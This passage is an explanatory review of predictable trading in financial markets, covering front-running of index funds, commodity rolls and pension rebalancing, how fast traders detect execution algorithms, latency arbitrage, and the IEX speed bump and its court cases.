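*S₀* is the starting price, *x* and *y* are the numbers of shares the trader and the fund have bought so far, and the dotted letters are their rates of buying. The constants *γ* and *η* measure lasting and temporary impact, as in the model by Carlin and colleagues, and *ε* is half the bid–ask spread.

The fund wants to minimise its purchase cost plus a penalty for buying early. The penalty is

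$$\lambda\int_0^{10}\left(\frac{y}{D}\right)^2dt$$

and *λ* is how much the manager cares about tracking error. If *λ* is zero, a fund trading alone buys at a constant rate over the ten days. As *λ* rises, it puts off more of the purchase until the close. The trader's best plan is also to buy at a constant rate if the fund waits. Tasitsiomi solves one version in which both choose their plans at the same time, and another in which the trader commits first and the fund responds.

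The paper's main parameters describe a fund buying 5 million shares of a $50 stock that has a 1% weight in the fund and annual volatility of 30%. Lasting impact adds 10 cents to the price for every million shares bought, and temporary impact adds $1 for every million shares bought per day. The table applies these parameters to four simple plans and, following Tasitsiomi, treats a purchase at the close as if the fund spread it over the last day.

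| Plan | Fund's average price | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Buy everything at the close, no trader | $55.51 | None |
| Buy everything at the close, trader supplies 1 million shares | $54.51 | None |
| Buy a fifth evenly over ten days, the rest at the close, no trader | $53.64 | 0.7 basis points |
| Buy everything evenly over ten days, no trader | $50.76 | 3.5 basis points |

Buying a fifth of the shares early saves 3.4% of the purchase cost, and it barely affects tracking error because the stock is only 1% of the fund. Tasitsiomi concludes that strict tracking costs a fund hundreds of basis points on each such purchase.

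The trader also saves the fund a dollar a share in the second row. In this model, lasting impact at the close depends only on the fund's total demand, regardless of who bought the shares first, and the trader's million shares ease the shortage at the end. Tasitsiomi reports that the trader profits in every case studied. That profit is payment for a service the fund could have performed itself by buying early. In other versions, the trader can do harm, for example by temporarily buying more shares than it plans to deliver to push the price up.

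Tasitsiomi aimed to estimate orders of magnitude, and even those depend heavily on the assumption that the fund would temporarily raise the price by 10% if it bought everything in one day. Under the square-root rule, an order would have to equal about 28 days of normal trading to move a stock this volatile that far. The model also has only one trader, so nobody else responds to a high closing price by selling more. The SpaceX auction on June 26 suggests that many such sellers can appear.

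### The monthly commodity roll

Most commodity index funds own futures contracts, since storing oil or cattle is impractical. A futures contract fixes a price today for delivery in a certain month. Before that month arrives, the fund has to sell its contract and buy one with a later delivery date, which is called rolling. Goldman Sachs created the best-known commodity index, now called the S&P GSCI. Under the index's published method, a fifth of the position moves to the later contract on each day from the fifth to the ninth business day of the month. Traders call this the Goldman roll.

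Rolling often means selling a contract at $70 and buying a later one at $71. The later contract is worth more at that moment, so the extra dollar is not in itself a loss. The fund loses money when the roll widens the gap. If other traders have already sold the near contract and bought the later one, the fund might sell at $69.90 and buy at $71.10, so the roll costs it 20 cents a barrel more than it would have a week earlier.

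In *Limits to Arbitrage and Commodity Index Investment* (2011), Yiqun Mou simulated a trader who sells the near contract and buys the later one before the index funds do, then reverses both positions during the Goldman roll. One version traded in the week before the roll and the other a week earlier. From January 2000 to March 2010, the annual Sharpe ratio (the average return above the interest rate, divided by its volatility) was as high as 4.4, compared with a ratio usually below 0.5 for the US stock market. Profits were higher when index funds were large relative to the market and lower when more arbitrage capital was available, as one would expect if the funds' trades were causing the price changes.

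Mou estimated that index investors gave up an average of 3.6% a year, or 30 basis points per monthly roll, which added up to billions of dollars over the decade. This probably overstates what they could have saved, because it compares the actual roll with an earlier one at the prices of the time. If all the funds had rolled a week earlier, they would have moved those prices too.

In *Liquidity, resiliency and market quality around predictable trades* (2016), however, Bessembinder, Carrion, Tuttle and Venkataraman found no evidence that traders systematically preyed on the United States Oil Fund, which held a large share of the near-month crude oil contracts and published its roll dates in advance. They used records of individual trading accounts to see who traded around those dates. On roll days, bid–ask spreads were narrower, more orders were waiting in the book and more accounts were supplying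 liquidity.

In their theory, as in Schoeneborn and Schied's, a trader does better to announce an order when its price impact fades and many other traders compete. Crude oil futures are among the most heavily traded contracts in the world, so the conditions for sunshine trading were unusually good. A fund rolling lean hogs or cocoa may not attract as many competitors. Narrow spreads on the day of the roll also don't rule out an earlier cost, since the gap between the two contracts may already have widened.

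Later research found little evidence that index funds have large, lasting effects on commodity prices. Hamilton and Wu, in *Effects of Index-Fund Investing on Commodity Futures Prices* (2015), found that index traders' positions in agricultural futures did not help predict returns. For oil, they found some evidence of an effect up to 2009, but not in later data. Yan, Irwin and Sanders, in *Sunshine vs. Predatory Trading Effects in Commodity Futures Markets* (2022), studied the yearly change in the indexes' weights instead of the monthly roll. They found that prices moved in the direction of the funds' trades, then mostly reversed within a couple of weeks. An index fund still pays for a temporary move if it trades at the worst moment, so these results are compatible with a smaller cost than Mou estimated.

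### Pension funds that return to 60/40

Many pension funds aim to keep a fixed proportion of their money in stocks, often about 60%, and the rest in bonds. When stocks do better than bonds, the share held in stocks rises above the target, and the fund rebalances by selling stocks and buying bonds. *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing* (Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone, 2025) examines whether these trades move the whole market.

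Researchers did not have records of what every fund traded, so they calculated what a typical fund would need to trade. Suppose a fund has $60 in stocks and $40 in bonds. If stocks rise 10% and bonds do not move, it has $66 in stocks out of $106, or 62.26%, and must sell $2.40 of stocks to return to 60%. For smaller moves, the share in stocks exceeds 60% by about 0.24 times the percentage by which stocks have beaten bonds since the last rebalancing. Anyone with daily prices can calculate this.

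The remaining question is when the fund trades. Harvey and colleagues used two rules:

- Under the calendar rule, the fund returns to 60% on the last business day of each month. The signal is the excess that has built up since the previous month-end, and they expected it to matter during the last week of the month.
- Under the threshold rule, the fund trades once the excess or shortfall passes a limit. Funds use different limits, so the signal averages 26 versions with limits from 0 to 2.5 percentage points.

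They then checked whether these signals predicted the next day's returns between 1997 and 2023, after allowing for recent price trends, volatility and economic news. When the calendar signal was one standard deviation higher, stocks returned 17 basis points less the next day and bonds rose by 2 basis points. For the threshold signal, the figures were 16 and 4. Almost all of the effect reversed within about two weeks, which suggests that the sellers were not acting on bad news about companies. The signals did not predict returns between 1961 and 1997, when fewer funds rebalanced in this way.

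The $16 billion cost estimate is based on two rebalancing rules. In the last week of a month, each percentage point of excess predicted a fall of about 0.39% in stocks relative to bonds. The average fund trades 1% of its portfolio twelve times a year, which puts the annual cost of the monthly rule at about 5 basis points (0.39% × 1% × 12). The same method gives about 11 basis points for the threshold rule under cautious assumptions about when funds trade. Harvey and colleagues average the two to get 8 basis points and multiply by $20 trillion of US retirement savings in stocks and bonds. This assumes all of that money follows one of the two rules, although it includes individual retirement accounts whose owners may rarely rebalance.

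Harvey and colleagues also simulated a trader who used the signals to trade stock and bond futures ahead of the funds. The strategy earned 10.2% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.11, compared with 0.35 for stocks alone. Without the worst months of the 2008–2009 crisis and March 2020, the ratio was 0.90. Profits were much higher in volatile markets, when other traders have less money to absorb the funds' orders.

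In June 2024, the researchers met executives from 16 public pension funds with about $2 trillion in total. Several executives said they already knew that others could trade ahead of their funds. One said it was easier to have the fund's own trading desk profit from the pattern than to persuade the investment committee to change the policy.

None of this measures how much front-runners add to the cost. Weekly futures data show that hedge funds and similar traders were usually net buyers when pension funds and other asset managers were net sellers. But a hedge fund that sold on Monday and bought back more on Thursday would look like a buyer in these data, so both predation and ordinary liquidity provision remain possible.

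Parker (2026), in *Discussion of "The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing"*, found the paper credible but its evidence indirect. The paper uses the last week of the month and a 2.5-point limit partly because those settings predicted returns best, which makes its statistical tests look stronger than they are. Its method also assumes that funds keep a stable target near 60%, but some change their target in response to events.

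Parker's larger objection is that a cost of 5 to 15 basis points is small compared with what investors may lose under rules that fix their share of stocks regardless of how volatile or expensive stocks are. By a rough calculation, waiting until the portfolio is 2.5 points off target costs about 8 basis points even if trading has no effect on prices. Parker adds that if selling after a rise were the right policy, the resulting price changes might be moving the market to where it should be rather than distorting it.

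### What the remedies cost

An index fund can buy some of a stock before the date it officially joins the index, or wait until afterwards and hope the price falls back. Either may save investors money, but the manager takes on tracking error, and clients may leave if the fund lags the index. Waiting was attractive in the 1990s, when about 4% of the rise reversed within a month, but by the 2010s there was little left to save. Buying early works best when few funds do it. If all of them bought three days early, traders would start buying before that.

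Index providers could solve the manager's problem by phasing in the change. If a provider made a tenth of the change in a stock's weight each day for ten days, the fund in Tasitsiomi's example could buy on the same schedule and pay about $50.76 a share with no tracking error. But the index would be out of date for two weeks, and the fund would have to trade every day. Phasing in a change also does not stop people from trading ahead of it. The Goldman roll already takes five days, and Mou still found a substantial cost.

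FTSE Russell, which used to update its US indexes once a year in June, moved to twice a year in 2026. More frequent reviews split the changes into smaller events and keep the indexes closer to the market. They also give a company near the cutoff more chances to enter, leave and enter again, and funds pay to trade each time. A provider can reduce this switching by requiring a company to pass the cutoff by a clear margin before it moves, but then some members no longer meet the index's definition. Nasdaq's faster entry for giant companies required funds to buy SpaceX within weeks of its listing, when few shares were available and the price was still swinging widely.

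Index providers can also make selection harder to predict. A committee chooses the members of the S&P 500 using judgement as well as fixed criteria, so traders can't be sure which eligible company will be next. This protects funds only until the announcement, when everyone learns what the funds must buy. It also lets a small group make decisions worth billions of dollars that outsiders cannot fully check.

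Harvey and colleagues simulated a pension fund rebalancing on one randomly chosen day each month. The average cost fell to 0.6 basis points a year, compared with about 5 under the calendar rule. But the fund's returns then differed from those of a month-end benchmark, with a tracking error of about 35 basis points. A fund that needs cash for pensions at the end of the month might also have to sell early and miss some of the return in between. The simulation changes only one fund's dates. If most funds chose random dates, their sales would no longer be concentrated in the same week, but anyone could still tell from past returns whether they would be buying or selling.

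## How fast traders learned to recognise execution algorithms, 2000s onward

An execution algorithm's instructions are private, unlike an index fund's next trades, which become public knowledge when the index provider announces a change. But the algorithms that spread through the industry in the 2000s mostly followed schedules that a broker could calculate before the first trade, so fast traders could look for regular patterns in public trade data.

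### Schedules set before trading starts

In 1998, Bertsimas and Lo defined best execution as the strategy with the lowest expected cost over a fixed period. If prices move at random and impact is proportional to the speed of trading, that strategy is to trade the same amount in every interval, as a TWAP does. *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?*, from July 2026, still uses TWAP as the baseline.

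Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, added the risk of waiting. A fund that sells slowly has less impact, but the price may fall while it still holds the shares. Almgren and Chriss therefore minimised the expected cost plus a penalty for its variance. If impact is proportional to speed, the number of shares left to sell at time *t* is

$$x(t) = X\,\frac{\sinh(\kappa(T-t))}{\sinh(\kappa T)}$$

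*X* is the size of the order and *T* is the deadline. The constant *κ* is higher for volatile stocks and cautious traders, and lower when fast trading is expensive. When *κ* is high, the trader sells more at the start, and as *κ* approaches zero the slices become equal.

None of these inputs changes during the sale, so the fund can fix the whole schedule in advance. If a news announcement is scheduled during the sale, the best plan is one fixed schedule up to the news and another after it. Almgren and Chriss also found that reacting to patterns in recent prices saved little, and that the saving did not grow with the size of the order, so large investors had little reason to depart from a fixed schedule. But the model represents other traders only through a price that worsens as the fund sells. It doesn't include traders who plan ahead, so it includes no cost for being predictable.

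The cautious schedule, unlike one with equal slices, can even reveal the size of the order. Suppose a fund sells 100,000 shares in five slices, with *κT* equal to 2. The slices are 34,501, 23,880, 17,132, 13,162 and 11,325 shares. An observer who knows the formula can work out the rest from the first three. Adding the first to the third and dividing by the second gives 2.162. Multiplying any slice by 2.162 and subtracting the one before it gives the next. The predicted slices stop shrinking after the fifth, which is where the order ends.

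In practice, each slice reaches the market as several small trades mixed with everyone else's, so the observer first has to find them.

### Traces in the public data

Exchanges usually publish the time, price and size of each trade without names. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) notes that coded identities like those in the Tokyo records are rare. Traders without them have to rely on indirect signs.

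The most obvious sign of an execution algorithm is a run of purchases or sales, but runs are common even without one dominant trader. In the market for E-mini futures, a heavily traded contract on the S&P 500 index, about 75% of orders that trade immediately go in the same direction as the previous one.

Fast traders can recognise execution algorithms by the timing of their orders. According to a summary by the research site CXO Advisory, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found that E-mini trading volume in the year to November 2011 was concentrated at the start of each minute, as one would expect if many programs sent their orders by the clock. A fast trader could measure the imbalance between buying and selling at that moment, infer which side the clock-driven programs were on, and trade before the next minute began. The concentration of volume shows that this was possible, but not how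 many firms did it.

Repeated sizes can also link trades. Castaldo's blog post *The Mouse Traders vs. the HFT Cats* (2012) quotes the same three researchers on E-mini trade sizes. Trades of 5, 10, 20, 25, 50 and 100 contracts were much more common than trades of neighbouring sizes, perhaps because people clicking on a screen prefer round numbers. An algorithm that divides 10,000 shares into 30 parts sends orders for 333 shares, a size few people would choose.

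Repeated refills at the same price suggest an iceberg order, which displays only part of its quantity. If someone buys the 500 shares on offer and another 500 appear at the same price, and this happens several times in a row, the seller probably has more to sell.

Some orders are hidden, and traders have to test for them by pinging. Cesari and colleagues describe a hidden order to buy 2,000 shares, of which 1,000 trade immediately and 1,000 remain in the book. Another trader sends an order to sell 1,000 shares at 51, with any part that does not trade immediately to be cancelled. If the shares sell when no buyer was displayed at that price, there was a hidden buyer. The trader has had to sell 1,000 shares to learn this, and still does not know whether the buyer wants more.

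### How many trades it takes

*On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, by three researchers at the hedge fund Capital Fund Management (CFM), calculates how long an observer would need if it used only the direction of trades. Count each purchase as +1 and each sale as −1. If directions are like coin flips, the total after *n* trades is typically about √*n* away from zero. A buyer responsible for a share *φ* of the trades adds *φn* to the total. The order begins to stand out when

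$$\varphi n \approx \sqrt{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \frac{1}{\varphi^2}$$

At 5% participation, this takes about 400 market trades, of which 20 belong to the order. Those 20 purchases equal the typical random imbalance between purchases and sales in 400 trades.

This threshold is low, because a market with no large order shows an imbalance of that size in about a third of all windows. *How efficiency shapes market impact* (Farmer, Gerig and colleagues, 2011) used an earlier version of the rule with a threshold of two standard deviations, which random trading exceeds about 5% of the time. The stricter threshold quadruples the number of market trades needed to detect an order, to about 100 for an order with 20% participation and 1,600 for one with 5%.

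The rule also shows why large orders are hard to hide. At the lower threshold, an order stands out after about 1/*φ* child trades, where *φ* is its share of market trades. An order of 100 child trades can stay below the threshold only if it makes up less than 1% of the market, which means spreading it over more than 10,000 market trades. An order twice as large must be spread over more than 40,000. Farmer and colleagues concluded that a very large order cannot escape detection because hiding it would take too long.

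That conclusion depends on trade directions being independent, and in real markets they are not. If other investors' split orders already create long runs of buying, one more buyer is harder to notice. The CFM researchers allow for this by assuming that the correlation between two trades *ℓ* places apart is *C*/√*ℓ*. Leaving out constant factors, the condition becomes

$$(\varphi n)^2 = n + C\,n^{3/2}$$

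They consider values of *C* between 0.01 and 0.1 realistic. Solving the equation gives these numbers of market trades:

| Order's share of trades | Independent directions | *C* = 0.01 | *C* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 26 | 41 |
| 10% | 100 | 110 | 260 |
| 5% | 400 | 490 | 2,300 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 26,000 | 1,000,000 |

Persistence makes little difference to how easily this method detects an aggressive order, but it can make a patient one practically undetectable. If a 1% order would take a million market trades to detect, it will usually have finished long before then.

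Real detection programs can use much more than the direction of trades. The CFM researchers mention regular timing and volume, clusters of similar sizes, and traces left by particular brokers and venues. Suppose a filter for time and size keeps every trade from a 5% order but only one in twenty of the others. The order then makes up just over half of the remaining trades. With independent directions and the two-standard-deviation threshold, the observer can detect the order after about 160 market trades instead of 1,600, including 8 of the order's own trades instead of 80. If the order's sizes and times vary, its trades pass the filter no more often than other trades do, so the observer must again rely on direction. The CFM researchers point out that a careful algorithm is designed to leave as little of this evidence as possible.

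### Whether markets recognise individual traders

This calculation is part of the dispute over Bonart's explanation of the square-root rule. In *Diffusive in plain sight*, Bonart (2026) assumes that prices would move at random with or without any particular trader, so the market's response has to adapt to each participant's habits. The CFM researchers object that this would require the market to sort an anonymous stream of trades by trader, which they find implausible for patient orders.

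*Diffusive Market Impact* (2026) suggests that the market may adjust to a pattern it has seen over years, even if it cannot detect a single order quickly. The two sides make different predictions about isolated orders. If the rule depends on a continuous stream of trading by the same investor, an order placed weeks after that investor's last one should not follow it. Many of CFM's own orders are spaced this far apart, and they seem to follow the rule, although the researchers say they need to look at the data again.

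CFM has also looked repeatedly for evidence that other traders react to its orders and has found very little. Some of that work is unpublished, and CFM is an unusually sophisticated investor whose orders may be harder to detect than a typical pension fund's. The finding still counts against the idea that fast traders recognise every large order.

### Small trades that test the market

A trader who recognises a large buyer may still not make money, because the price may not move. In *Exploratory Trading* (2012), Clark-Joseph found that some fast traders seemed able to tell when it would. The study used confidential records held by the US futures regulator that identified the account behind every E-mini message over 32 trading days, from September 17 to November 1, 2010. Clark-Joseph classified 30 of the 41,778 accounts that traded the main contract as high-frequency traders. These 30 accounts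 took part in 46.7% of the volume and together earned about $1.5 million a day before fees.

Eight of the 30 firms consistently made money on aggressive orders, which trade immediately against orders waiting in the book. An aggressive order has to gain about $6.35 per contract to cover fees and half the spread. The eight firms gained between $7.75 and $7.90 per contract on orders for more than 20 contracts, but only about $4.14 on smaller orders, so they lost money on the smaller ones. These made up 61% of their aggressive orders but less than 5% of the volume, and cost each firm about $7,150 a day, or 7% of its profits.

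Clark-Joseph argues that the small orders gave traders information about supply. Further buying is easy to predict in this market, but it usually doesn't move the price because sellers replace the orders that have just traded. A trader can buy a few contracts to see how sellers respond. If new sell orders appear, trading ahead of the expected buyers will not earn enough to cover the spread. If the remaining sellers withdraw, the next wave of buying will probably push the price up, so the trader buys a larger amount.

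In Clark-Joseph's model, the expected gain from a one-contract test is

$$Nvu(1-\alpha) - \alpha$$

*N* is the size of the follow-up order, *v* is the chance of predictable buying or selling, *u* is the chance that supply is thin, and *α* is the cost of trading one contract, measured in ticks (the smallest price step, worth $12.50). With *N* = 100, *v* = 0.5, *u* = 0.2 and *α* = 0.6, the test costs 0.6 ticks and yields an average gain of 4 ticks, for an average net profit of $42.50. Trading ahead of every expected wave of buying or selling without testing would lose an average of 0.4 ticks per contract, because supply is thin only a fifth of the time.

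Watching other traders' small orders is less informative than sending test orders. Another trader may be buying because of news that is also making sellers withdraw, in which case the withdrawal is poor evidence of how the order book responds to ordinary buying. A firm that sends its own test order knows it isn't buying because of news.

Clark-Joseph used this to test the theory. The change in the order book after a firm's own small order should help explain that firm's later profits, beyond what the latest small order from anyone would explain. It should not help explain other traders' profits, because they cannot tell whose order it was. The data showed this pattern. The firms also lost money even on their smallest orders that took them further from a neutral position, so the losses were not just the cost of closing unwanted positions.

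It is less certain that the tests earned more than they lost. Measured directly, the extra profit explained by the firms' own tests, which used orders of up to 10 contracts, was only 4.5% of what those orders lost. But this leaves out the bad trades that the tests helped the firms avoid. In a simulation that included them, the gains exceeded the losses by about 15%, or by more than a third with a stricter rule for when to trade. However, the simulated trader could see tests by all eight firms, which no real firm could. Clark-Joseph also warns that shares may not have the predictable demand that makes the method work in index futures.

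### Direction is easier to learn than size

Public data are most useful for predicting direction. A trader who expects more buying may not need to know whether it will come from one fund or ten. Showing that a single large order exists is harder, and depends on the order making up a large share of trading volume or having regular times, sizes or refills. Traders usually cannot tell from the data how much of the order remains, since orders for 50,000 and 500,000 shares can begin with identical trades.

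An observer can still estimate which anonymous trades belong to the same parent order from the way orders usually behave. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud, 2025) grouped anonymous trades into artificial parent orders that reproduced the average price impact of real ones. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) repeated the exercise on simulated trades whose true parent orders were known. The artificial orders again matched the average impact closely, except for small orders. But the square-root rule, under which price impact grows with the square root of order size, holds even when researchers randomly shuffle the traders' identities, so matching it does not mean that the method has found the real orders.

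Farmer and colleagues cite evidence that the chance of an order being larger than *v* shares falls roughly as *v*⁻¹·⁵. If a fund has already bought 30,000 shares, this implies a 35% chance that it will buy at least another 30,000 and a 3% chance that the order will reach 300,000. The median remaining amount is about 18,000 shares, but the average is 60,000 because a few orders are very large.

The rival in the first worked example, who buys 30,000 shares after three slices and pays a one-cent spread, needs another three slices to break even. With these odds, the rival would lose money about 65% of the time, even if it always identified the order correctly and sold just as the order ended. Its average profit would still be about $450, but only because of the occasional very large order.

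## Predictable order routing, latency arbitrage and the IEX speed bump, 2007–2026

An observer may need hundreds of trades to recognise a parent order from public data. But when a broker splits one child order across several exchanges, fast traders can anticipate the rest from the first trade within a fraction of a millisecond.

### The order protection rule

In 2005 the SEC adopted the order protection rule (Rule 611), and trading firms had to comply from 2007. Katten's *The SEC Is Through With the Trade-Through Rule* explains that nobody may buy above the lowest offer on another exchange, or sell below the highest bid, without first trading against that better quote. If shares are for sale at $50.01 on exchange A, a buyer generally can't ignore that offer and pay $50.02 on exchange B.

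The rule protects only the best price on each exchange. Its most important exception lets a broker send orders to all the better-priced exchanges at once instead of waiting for each to reply. Brokers do this with a program called a smart order router.

Anyone with a data feed can see which exchanges show the best price and so work out where a large order has to go next. Brokers would send orders to most of these exchanges even without the rule, because they have a separate duty to seek good prices for their clients. The rule mainly stopped them from skipping an exchange.

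### One order at four exchanges

Suppose exchanges A, B, C and D each show 2,500 shares for sale at $50.01, with plenty more at $50.02. A fund's router sends each exchange an order to buy 2,500 shares at up to $50.02. The orders leave together but travel over lines of different lengths. A fast trader with a computer next to exchange A sees the first trade and can get a message to the other three exchanges in 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

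| Exchange | Fund's order arrives | Fast messages arrive | Result for the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 microseconds | – | Buys at $50.01 |
| B | 250 microseconds | 300 microseconds | Buys at $50.01 |
| C | 500 microseconds | 300 microseconds | Sellers have cancelled; buys at $50.02 |
| D | 600 microseconds | 300 microseconds | Fast trader has bought the shares and resells them at $50.02 |

The fund pays $50 more than it would have at the displayed prices, or one basis point on a $500,000 order. Half of this goes to the fast trader at D and half to the sellers at C.

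The sellers at C may just have been managing their risk. A market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, might want to sell only 2,500 shares but offer that many on each of the four exchanges to improve its chance of a trade. Once it sells at A, it cancels the other offers. In that case, the screens showed 10,000 shares when far fewer were for sale.

The trader at D risks a loss because the trade at A may have been the whole order. If the price doesn't rise, the trader has to sell at the $50.00 bid and loses a cent a share, the same amount it would have gained if the price had risen. Before fees, it therefore has to be right more than half the time to make a profit.

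*A limit order book model for latency arbitrage* (Cohen and Szpruch, 2011) assumes that a fast trader knows exactly how many shares a slower one is about to buy on a single exchange. The fast trader buys that many shares first, then offers them at the highest price the slower trader's order would have reached. If sellers offer 2,500 shares in each one-cent range above the best offer, spread evenly over fractions of a cent, an order for 10,000 shares would normally cost an average of 2 cents a share more than the best offer. The fast trader makes the slower one pay 4 cents more than the best offer on every share and keeps the $200 difference.

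That profit is risk-free, but the fast trader can't increase it by buying more than 10,000 shares, because nobody would buy the extra ones. Cohen and Szpruch find that a small tax on trading could stop the practice. In this example, a tax of 0.02% on each purchase and sale would cost the fast trader about $200 and the slow one about $100, so the slow trader would still be better off. A lower tax would raise everyone's costs without changing the fast trader's behaviour.

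### The Royal Bank of Canada's router

Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys* (2014) describes how Brad Katsuyama, a trader at the Royal Bank of Canada in New York, noticed that shares vanished from the screen when he tried to buy them. In his team's tests, an order sent to one exchange usually bought everything on display there. An order sent to all the exchanges did not, although the exchange it reached first still filled its part in full. The tests showed that timing mattered, but they did not show whether other traders were cancelling their offers or buying the shares first.

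The team's remedy, a router called Thor, delayed the orders to the nearer exchanges so that every order arrived at the same time. In the example above, the router would hold back the order for A by 500 microseconds, the one for B by 350 and the one for C by 100. All four would arrive at 600 microseconds, before news of any trade could travel between exchanges.

The pieces of a child order do not have to arrive at exactly the same time. According to Judge Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, information takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. Other traders therefore have no time to react if the pieces arrive within 185 microseconds of each other. This protects one child order, but the next one still gives observers more evidence of a large buyer.

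### Flash orders in 2009

Some exchanges deliberately showed orders to other traders before sending them elsewhere. If Nasdaq received an order to buy but another exchange had a better offer, the order protection rule prevented Nasdaq from filling the order at its own worse price. With a flash order, Nasdaq first showed it to some of its members for a fraction of a second. A member could match the better price and take the trade. If none did, Nasdaq sent the order to the other exchange.

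The smaller exchange Direct Edge had used flash orders since 2006, and Nasdaq introduced them in June 2009. Critics said a fast member could see the flash, buy the shares on another exchange and offer them back at a higher price. With flashing, the trader who had posted the best public price might also lose the trade to someone who only matched it. In July, Senator Charles Schumer asked the SEC to ban the practice. Nasdaq dropped it at the start of September, and the SEC proposed a ban later that month but never adopted it.

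Barone and Lillo summarise a study by Skjeltorp, Sojli and Tham, who found that liquidity on Nasdaq improved when flash orders began and that market quality worsened when they ended. The result fits the theory of sunshine trading. Recovery from the financial crisis is a less likely explanation, because conditions worsened again when flash orders ended. But the experiment lasted only three months, and an average improvement does not rule out front-running of particular orders.

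### Latency arbitrage and the dispute over *Flash Boys*

Fast traders can also profit through latency arbitrage, in which they react first to public price changes and don't need to predict anyone's order. If S&P 500 futures rise in Chicago, funds that hold the index's shares should rise too, but offers to sell those funds at the old price remain on other exchanges for a moment. The first trader to reach those offers can buy at the old price.

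The two practices hurt different traders. In the four-exchange example, the fund loses because the offers it is trying to take disappear. In latency arbitrage, whoever posted the stale offer loses, which may be a market maker or a fund trading patiently with limit orders. The two can overlap, because a large purchase on A and B may make the old price on C stale.

Lewis's book covered both and concluded that the market was "rigged". Bill Harts, who ran a lobby group for high-frequency traders, replied in 2016 that widespread latency arbitrage was "a myth". Defenders of fast trading point out that electronic markets made trading much cheaper. But Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, note that most of the decline in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The decline is therefore weak evidence for the benefits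 of the later race to save microseconds.

Aquilina and colleagues tested these competing claims using the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Ordinary market data show the trader who took a stale offer but omit those who tried and failed. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

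The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by only 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 22% of trading volume, but the average race was worth only about £2, so all the races in an average stock were worth about £1,100 a day. About a fifth of races had lost money one second later.

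Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading volume, or 0.53 basis points of volume outside the races. Investors paid an effective spread of just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%. For the fund in the first worked example, which bought $15 million of shares, 0.53 basis points is about $800, compared with a total trading cost of $23,250. Latency arbitrage is therefore a small expense for a large order, but it adds up across the market.

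Extending the London results to stock markets worldwide gives about $5 billion a year. Rosenbaum describes this in the opinion as money that investors lose, which goes further than the study. The six most active firms won 82% of the races, but they also supplied 42% of the shares or bids that the winners took. Much of the $5 billion therefore moves between fast firms, although they may recover their losses by charging everyone a wider spread.

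The results also depend on the definition of a race. When the researchers counted attempts up to 3 milliseconds apart, the share of volume in races doubled to 44%. A wider definition includes more real races, but also more trades that happened close together by chance.

### How the IEX speed bump works

Katsuyama and several colleagues left the bank and founded IEX, a trading venue that became a stock exchange in 2016. Every incoming order passes through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays it by 350 microseconds. The price data IEX receives from other exchanges bypass the coil.

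The coil's delay mainly helps pegged orders, whose prices the exchange adjusts automatically. Suppose the best bid is $50.00 and the best offer is $50.01, and a fund has an order on IEX to buy at the midpoint, $50.005. Both quotes then fall by a cent on other exchanges, so the midpoint drops to $49.995. Without the coil, a fast trader could sell to the fund at $50.005 before IEX updated the order, then buy the shares back elsewhere at $50.00. The coil delays the trader's order long enough for IEX to lower the fund's price first.

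The coil protects a resting order only when IEX itself changes the order's price. It does not protect an ordinary limit order, because a market maker's cancellation of a stale offer has to pass through the same coil as the orders of the traders racing to take that offer.

IEX therefore added a program that predicts price changes. When bids at the best price start to disappear from other exchanges, the program predicts that the price is about to fall and switches on a signal for up to two milliseconds. Investors can use a D-Limit order, a displayed limit order that IEX moves to a less aggressive price while the signal is on. For example, IEX might lower a D-Limit bid from $50.00 to $49.99, so the investor avoids buying at $50.00 just before the price falls.

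### The approvals and the court cases

The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, after a dispute over whether a delayed quote could count as immediately available and so qualify for the order protection rule. It decided that the delay was too short to matter in practice. In 2020 it approved D-Limit orders, and Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers, challenged the approval in court.

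IEX's main evidence was that 24% of its trading took place during the 0.007% of the day when the signal was on, or about 1.6 seconds of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the approval in 2022, reasoning that only luck or extremely fast technology could concentrate orders in such short moments.

The figure shows that trading clusters around price changes, but some of that trading may not be latency arbitrage. A fund's own order can trigger IEX's signal. If the order's first pieces take the best bids on other exchanges, the signal may predict that the price is about to fall, and IEX may lower its D-Limit bids before the last piece gets through the coil. The fund would then see quotes fade on IEX, as they did at exchange C in the example. A broker can avoid this by sending the IEX piece early enough to allow for the extra 350 microseconds.

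IEX next proposed a similar system for options, and the SEC approved it in September 2025. US exchanges list about 1.5 million options, compared with roughly 11,000 shares and similar securities. When one share price changes, a market maker may have to update its quotes for hundreds or thousands of options. Market makers on the new exchange can choose to have IEX automatically cancel or reprice their stale quotes, but ordinary investors' orders do not receive this protection.

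Citadel Securities sued again, and Rosenbaum rejected its objections in a unanimous ruling on May 29, 2026. Five market makers had told the SEC that latency arbitrage was common and costly in options. One spent at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses, and another had left the business because of the cost of keeping up. IEX estimated that its system would affect quotes for less than 0.001% of the day on average. Citadel replied that the figure reached 0.2% for some options and that ordinary orders might cluster in those moments, but it offered no data on clustering.

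The court considered only whether the SEC had acted reasonably on the evidence it had, which is easier to show than that IEX's system will lower investors' costs. The five market makers also expected to benefit from the rule, so they were not neutral witnesses.

IEX opened its options market on October 2, 2026, according to the clearing house OCC (2026), so there is not yet good evidence on its effects. IEX's stock exchange, which investors can choose if they prefer its delay, handled just over 4% of US share trading in the third quarter of 2026, or about 8.5% of on-exchange trading.

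### Frequent batch auctions

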